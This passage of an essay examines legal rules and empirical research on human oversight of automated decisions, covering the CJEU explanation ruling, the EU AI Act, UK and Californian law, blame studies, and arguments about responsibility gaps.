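In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU had to decide what counts as a proper explanation of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information did not match the real assessment.

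An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer needed the data about her, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year, so she could check that the information was true.

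The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court held that a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A country can't exempt trade secrets in general, as an Austrian provision did.

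An auditor could use the expert's list to find a biased weight, but most customers could not. An explanation such as "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for another year" is far easier for them to act on, but it doesn't show whether the address should matter. The customer also has to trust that the explanation is true, and in this case she had good reason to doubt it.

A rule-based system could easily give the care worker such an explanation by stating that the office would have paid if she had selected a listed good cause. With a trained model, developers can change one input, run her claim again and report the new score. They might find that "laid off" would have brought her above 0.5, which is accurate but doesn't help her because she did quit.

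Adding a caseworker can weaken the claimant's right to an explanation. The GDPR guarantees information about the "logic involved" at least where the decision is automated in the sense of Article 22. If a caseworker is meaningfully involved, this guarantee may no longer require the office to explain the model to the claimant, even though the score influenced the result. Public agencies often have a separate duty to give reasons, but the caseworker's reasons may never mention the score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to close some of this gap by giving people a right to learn what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them, whether or not a person made it.

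### An oversight duty postponed to 2027

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit, hiring and public benefits, so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

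These duties require oversight to be possible, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could comply on paper with reviewers who catch very few. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring, but that neither the Act nor the GDPR indicates which arrangement to use instead. Most of the abilities in Article 14 apply at the end of the process. A stop button is trivial monitoring and a power to reverse the output is endpoint action, while nothing obliges a developer to let the overseer's answers shape the work during the process.

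None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules after the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefits model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost four years before the oversight rules apply to it.

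The same regulation relaxed a duty to train staff. Organisations originally had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This weakens a point made in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), which cited the Act's emphasis on AI literacy as a partial answer to the worry that overseers don't know enough to challenge a system.

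Rule-based systems mostly fall outside the AI Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Article 14 would probably not have required a human overseer for Robodebt's averaging formula, but a European agency using it would still have had to comply with the GDPR.

Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act does not settle who pays for harm. They see human oversight as a way to assign liability, since an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be sued. But people can still sue the organisation that relied on it, as they can when an organisation relies on a spreadsheet. The GDPR already lets people claim compensation from the organisation responsible for unlawful processing of their data. The EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and so allow claims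 against its manufacturer without proof of fault. Those rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would help an injured pedestrian more than someone wrongly refused benefits.

### What Britain and California require of the person

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act's provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They allow most such decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

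Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions aren't entirely automated if somebody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A person who could only release or stop letters would probably satisfy that test, even if she never read them.

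The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes a demanding interpretation of "meaningful" in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be trained to understand the system and its limits, should consider the relevant facts, and should have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This review has to happen for every decision. Designing the system, entering the data or checking a sample doesn't count.

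By this standard, Wisconsin's managers were not meaningfully involved when they approved unemployment holds in batches, because nobody could show that staff had reviewed each hold. Random audits wouldn't count either, even though 400 careful audits might catch more serious problems than 8,000 hurried approvals. An office could therefore comply better with the draft guidance while finding fewer errors. It would do best to openly treat the decisions the system makes with high confidence as automated, provide the safeguards, and still audit them.

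Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the regulator their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.

The draft guidance protects people less when a system applies fixed rules. It suggests that a system isn't making a decision when it merely applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards to accept. That is sensible for payment cards, but a program that denies benefits to everyone who ticks "quit" also applies a rule set in advance. The ICO treats refusing a benefit as a significant effect, and its own benefits example is a system that profiles claimants. The Act's wording has no exception for rules. If agencies nevertheless read the guidance broadly, claimants could lose the right to a human review in the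 kind of system that caused the Robodebt debts.

California's privacy rules avoid this problem because they apply to technology that uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The state's privacy agency (CPPA) refused a commenter's request to put AI back into the definition, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules cover any such technology, including AI. *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*, a law firm article on Mondaq, likewise says the definition may cover plain automation.

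According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a Californian business falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who denies fifty claims in ten seconds is very unlikely to meet the analysis requirement. The rules apply only to businesses, so they do not cover the state's own unemployment office.

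| Law | What the person has to do | Fixed written rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decide without drawing strongly on the score | Covered | In force |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Be meaningfully involved in each decision | Covered by the wording, but draft guidance leaves out simple preset rules | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | Covered if they replace human decision-making | In force, but existing users have until January 2027 |
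| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Mostly excluded | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Blame when the driver and the car both fail

Legislators can decide who owes an explanation, but jurors and the public form their own views about who is at fault. Edmond Awad and colleagues studied these views in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read short stories in which a car with two "drivers" killed a pedestrian. One driver was in control and the other could intervene, and the researchers varied whether each was a person or a machine.

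In some stories, the driver in control was on a safe course until the other driver intervened and steered into the pedestrian. Only the driver who intervened had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. In other stories, the driver in control headed for the pedestrian and the other driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. When a person and a machine shared control in these stories, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix faulty automation, and that legislators might have to set safety standards.

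Later studies only partly agree. Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) asked people about crashes of partially automated cars and found that they mainly blamed the driver, even while recognising that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid. That is more troubling than the original result, because it suggests that explaining the driver's difficulties to a jury may not help her much. But Matija Franklin and colleagues (2021) compared self-driving cars with human drivers in situations of varying difficulty and found that people blamed the automated cars more. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) reported harsher judgements of automation even when it shared control with a person. People don't seem to excuse machines in general. Whom they blame probably depends on whether a person was present who could have acted, and on how the story describes that person's job.

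In a mock-jury experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682 participants). They randomly assigned each participant to read that the radiologist had worked without AI, that an AI had also missed the problem, or that an AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

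| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right than for making the same miss without AI, by 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly reduce blame, unless participants knew how rarely the AI missed anything. Telling participants about the AI's false alarms eliminated the added blame for the missed bleed. It also reduced the added blame for the missed cancer, but with only about 130 people in each group, that reduction could be due to chance.

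A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when she thought they were wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false. She rejects 47 and is right about 45, sparing those patients further tests. Only the other two patients have grounds to sue her, and in both cases the AI was right. If fear of those two lawsuits makes her accept all 100 flags, the hospital loses most of the benefit it wanted from her review. Albright's explanation of why bail judges followed lenient recommendations is similar, since official advice also changed what a judge risked with each decision.

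Short written stories are a poor guide to how often patients would win in court. Participants judged alone, within minutes, and the researchers told them as fact that the radiologist had missed something visible. Jurors hear experts argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade each other. In a study by Anupam Jena and colleagues (2012), American doctors won about 80 percent of the malpractice cases that reached a verdict, whereas only 44 percent of participants sided with the radiologist over the missed bleed when there was no AI. Most disputes end before a verdict because patients drop them or insurers settle.

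The differences between versions of a story are more informative than the percentages, since only the detail about the AI changed. Those differences could still shrink after a week of testimony in which the AI was a minor point, or grow if a lawyer kept returning to it. The driving studies resemble court decisions even less, because participants' blame ratings lead to no sentence or damages and don't have to be unanimous.

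### A responsibility gap or a scapegoat

Philosophers have worried about the opposite possibility, that nobody is to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. When people wrote all of a machine's rules, the manufacturer or the operator usually met both conditions. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

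The argument works better for particular errors than for the decision to use the machine. The benefits office can't know in advance that its model will wrongly deny the care worker's claim, but it does know that about 240 of the model's confident decisions will be wrong. If it uses the model anyway, it can reasonably answer for all 240, as a company answers for the share of its products that turn out faulty. There may still be a gap in moral blame, because the errors can happen even when every employee acts carefully.

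Written rules don't create the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because people chose the rules. But people may know who wrote a rule and still not act on that knowledge, as the long delay over Robodebt showed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator can protect the technology in a similar way, because the nearest person takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misjudged the state of a valve partly because an indicator light showed the command sent to the valve and not its actual position. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little practice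 at flying manually in such conditions.

Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people who review automated decisions take on responsibility without receiving any power. He concludes that the executives and engineers who design the review process should be accountable for it.

Elish's cases show that this happens but not how often, and they come from settings where one identifiable person was at the controls. The findings of Awad and Beckers fit that pattern, but office decisions fit it less well. The patients who objected to Cigna's bulk denials sued the company, not the doctors who signed them, and a claimant often doesn't know her caseworker's name. In offices, the greater danger may be that a reviewer's signature protects the organisation while the reviewer suffers little. A person in a crumple zone can also be at fault. Uber's operator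 had a nearly impossible job but was also looking away from the road.

### Green's objection and four conditions

Ben Green thinks requiring human oversight of government algorithms is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't provide the oversight they call for. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency that could never justify basing decisions on a dubious risk score alone can adopt the score by promising that an official will have the final say. If the score then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

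The evidence for his first claim is substantial but mixed. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. But hotline workers in Allegheny County often recognised scores that were too low, and child-protection teams in Colorado seem to have used a score well because they knew what it left out. People can sometimes oversee these systems well, but a rule that assumes they always can is hard to defend.

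Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is hard to test, because it would take evidence that agencies would have rejected particular tools if they couldn't have promised a human check. Nobody appears to have collected that evidence. The claim is still plausible, because laws that apply only to automated decisions give organisations a reason to say that a person decides. Clyde adds that an office with enough staff to review every decision thoroughly enough to defend it as its own would have little need for automation.

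Green would replace individual sign-off with institutional review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan, and the agency could proceed only after a democratic process approved it. This places the burden on the people who choose the system, and it could have prevented some of the damage in Michigan, where a test on a few hundred cases should have revealed that most fraud findings were wrong. But institutions can also approve systems without proper scrutiny, and ministers and senior officials defended Robodebt for years after critics had explained the flaw. Institutional review also happens before most unexpected problems appear, so an agency would still need someone who can notice problems like the forced resignations.

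Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) give a more constructive account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise it, oversight is effective if, and only if, the overseer

- understands the system and the situation well enough,
- has the self-control to act on her own judgement,
- has the power to intervene effectively, and
- has intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

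The conditions help to locate a failure. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare-benefit claims had power over the result but couldn't know why the model had selected a family. Cigna's medical directors could refuse to sign, but the company used scorecards to count how many cases they cleared. A reviewer who is tired by her ninetieth approval may understand the system and mean well but still lack the self-control to read the next request.

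It is less clear that meeting all four conditions is enough. Experienced, well-intentioned radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Sterz and colleagues could reply that a radiologist who misses a cancer doesn't fully understand the situation at that moment, but then "understanding" includes noticing every problem, and nobody could confirm in advance that an overseer has it. The conditions are more useful as a list of what an organisation owes its reviewers. Managers control whether reviewers have training, information, time, authority and suitable incentives. If a reviewer lacked one of these, there is good reason to hold the managers responsible for what she missed.

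### Does more interaction blur responsibility?

Even a well-equipped reviewer may share so much of the work with the machine that nobody can separate the reviewer's contribution from the machine's. Chiodo and colleagues think this makes a trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

1. Whenever the program asks a person a question that matters, it reveals something about what it is doing. More questions therefore make the process easier to explain.
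2. Each answer affects what the program does next, including what it asks.
3. Each question also affects how the person sees the case, and so how she answers later ones.
4. The result therefore depends on the whole exchange, and nobody can isolate the effect of one answer by changing it and keeping everything else the same.
5. When a person only approves a result at the end, her effect is obvious, because the result would not have taken effect without her approval.
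6. So arrangements that are easier to explain make responsibility harder to assign, and the other way round.

The fourth step is the most important. Suppose the Colorado tool suggests asking the care worker whether she complained before leaving, and the adjudicator removes the question. The office later denies the claim for lack of evidence that she complained. The office might have denied the claim even if the adjudicator had kept the question, although removing it appears to have caused the denial. The care worker's answer might have led the tool to suggest asking about alternative shifts, and a bad answer to that could also have led to a denial.

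A good log solves part of this problem. If the office keeps the model version, its settings and every input, engineers can usually rerun the program up to the deleted question, put the question back and see what the tool would have suggested next, but they can't do the same with the adjudicator. Twelve yes/no answers allow 4,096 possible exchanges, and the log contains only one. The office could ask several other adjudicators to continue from the changed point. If nearly all of them paid the claim, that would be fairly good evidence that the deletion mattered. This is too expensive for routine claims but feasible for a lawsuit or an inquiry.

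Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect replays. If the adjudicator made two mistakes and either alone would have led to a denial, correcting just one changes nothing, so neither mistake seems to have caused the result. Courts already face this problem when two people independently start fires that merge and burn down a house, and judges don't normally conclude that nobody is responsible.

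Chiodo and colleagues look for a solution in British court cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and doctors couldn't determine which exposure had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk. In 2006 the House of Lords divided the damages according to each employer's contribution, so an employer responsible for 30 percent of the exposure might pay 30 percent of the damages. Parliament changed this the same year to let victims recover full damages from any one liable employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.

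The comparison helps the victim but is less useful for dividing the damages among those responsible. Years of exposure give a rough measure of each employer's share, but there is no equivalent for biased training data, a confusing screen and an overworked reviewer. Parliament's solution is the better model because it needs no such measure at the start. The care worker would recover her money from the office, which could dispute the shares with its contractor afterwards.

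Making the organisation liable in this way removes much of the trade-off. The claimant can get an explanation, a new decision or her money without knowing which of the twelve answers was wrong. The office still needs to know so that it can retrain a person or repair the software, and before it disciplines anyone. Individual blame becomes harder to assign, but some added difficulty may be welcome because such blame often falls on whoever was closest to the error.

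The SCHUFA case also suggests that the trade-off is less general than the argument implies. SCHUFA gave the bank only a single number, so the two hardly interacted. If the argument held here, the decision would have been hard to explain, but responsibility for it would have been easy to assign. The bank couldn't explain the score to the woman, and SCHUFA said that the decision was the bank's, so she had neither an explanation nor a clear party to hold responsible. More communication between the two organisations would probably have made both the explanation and the responsibility clearer.
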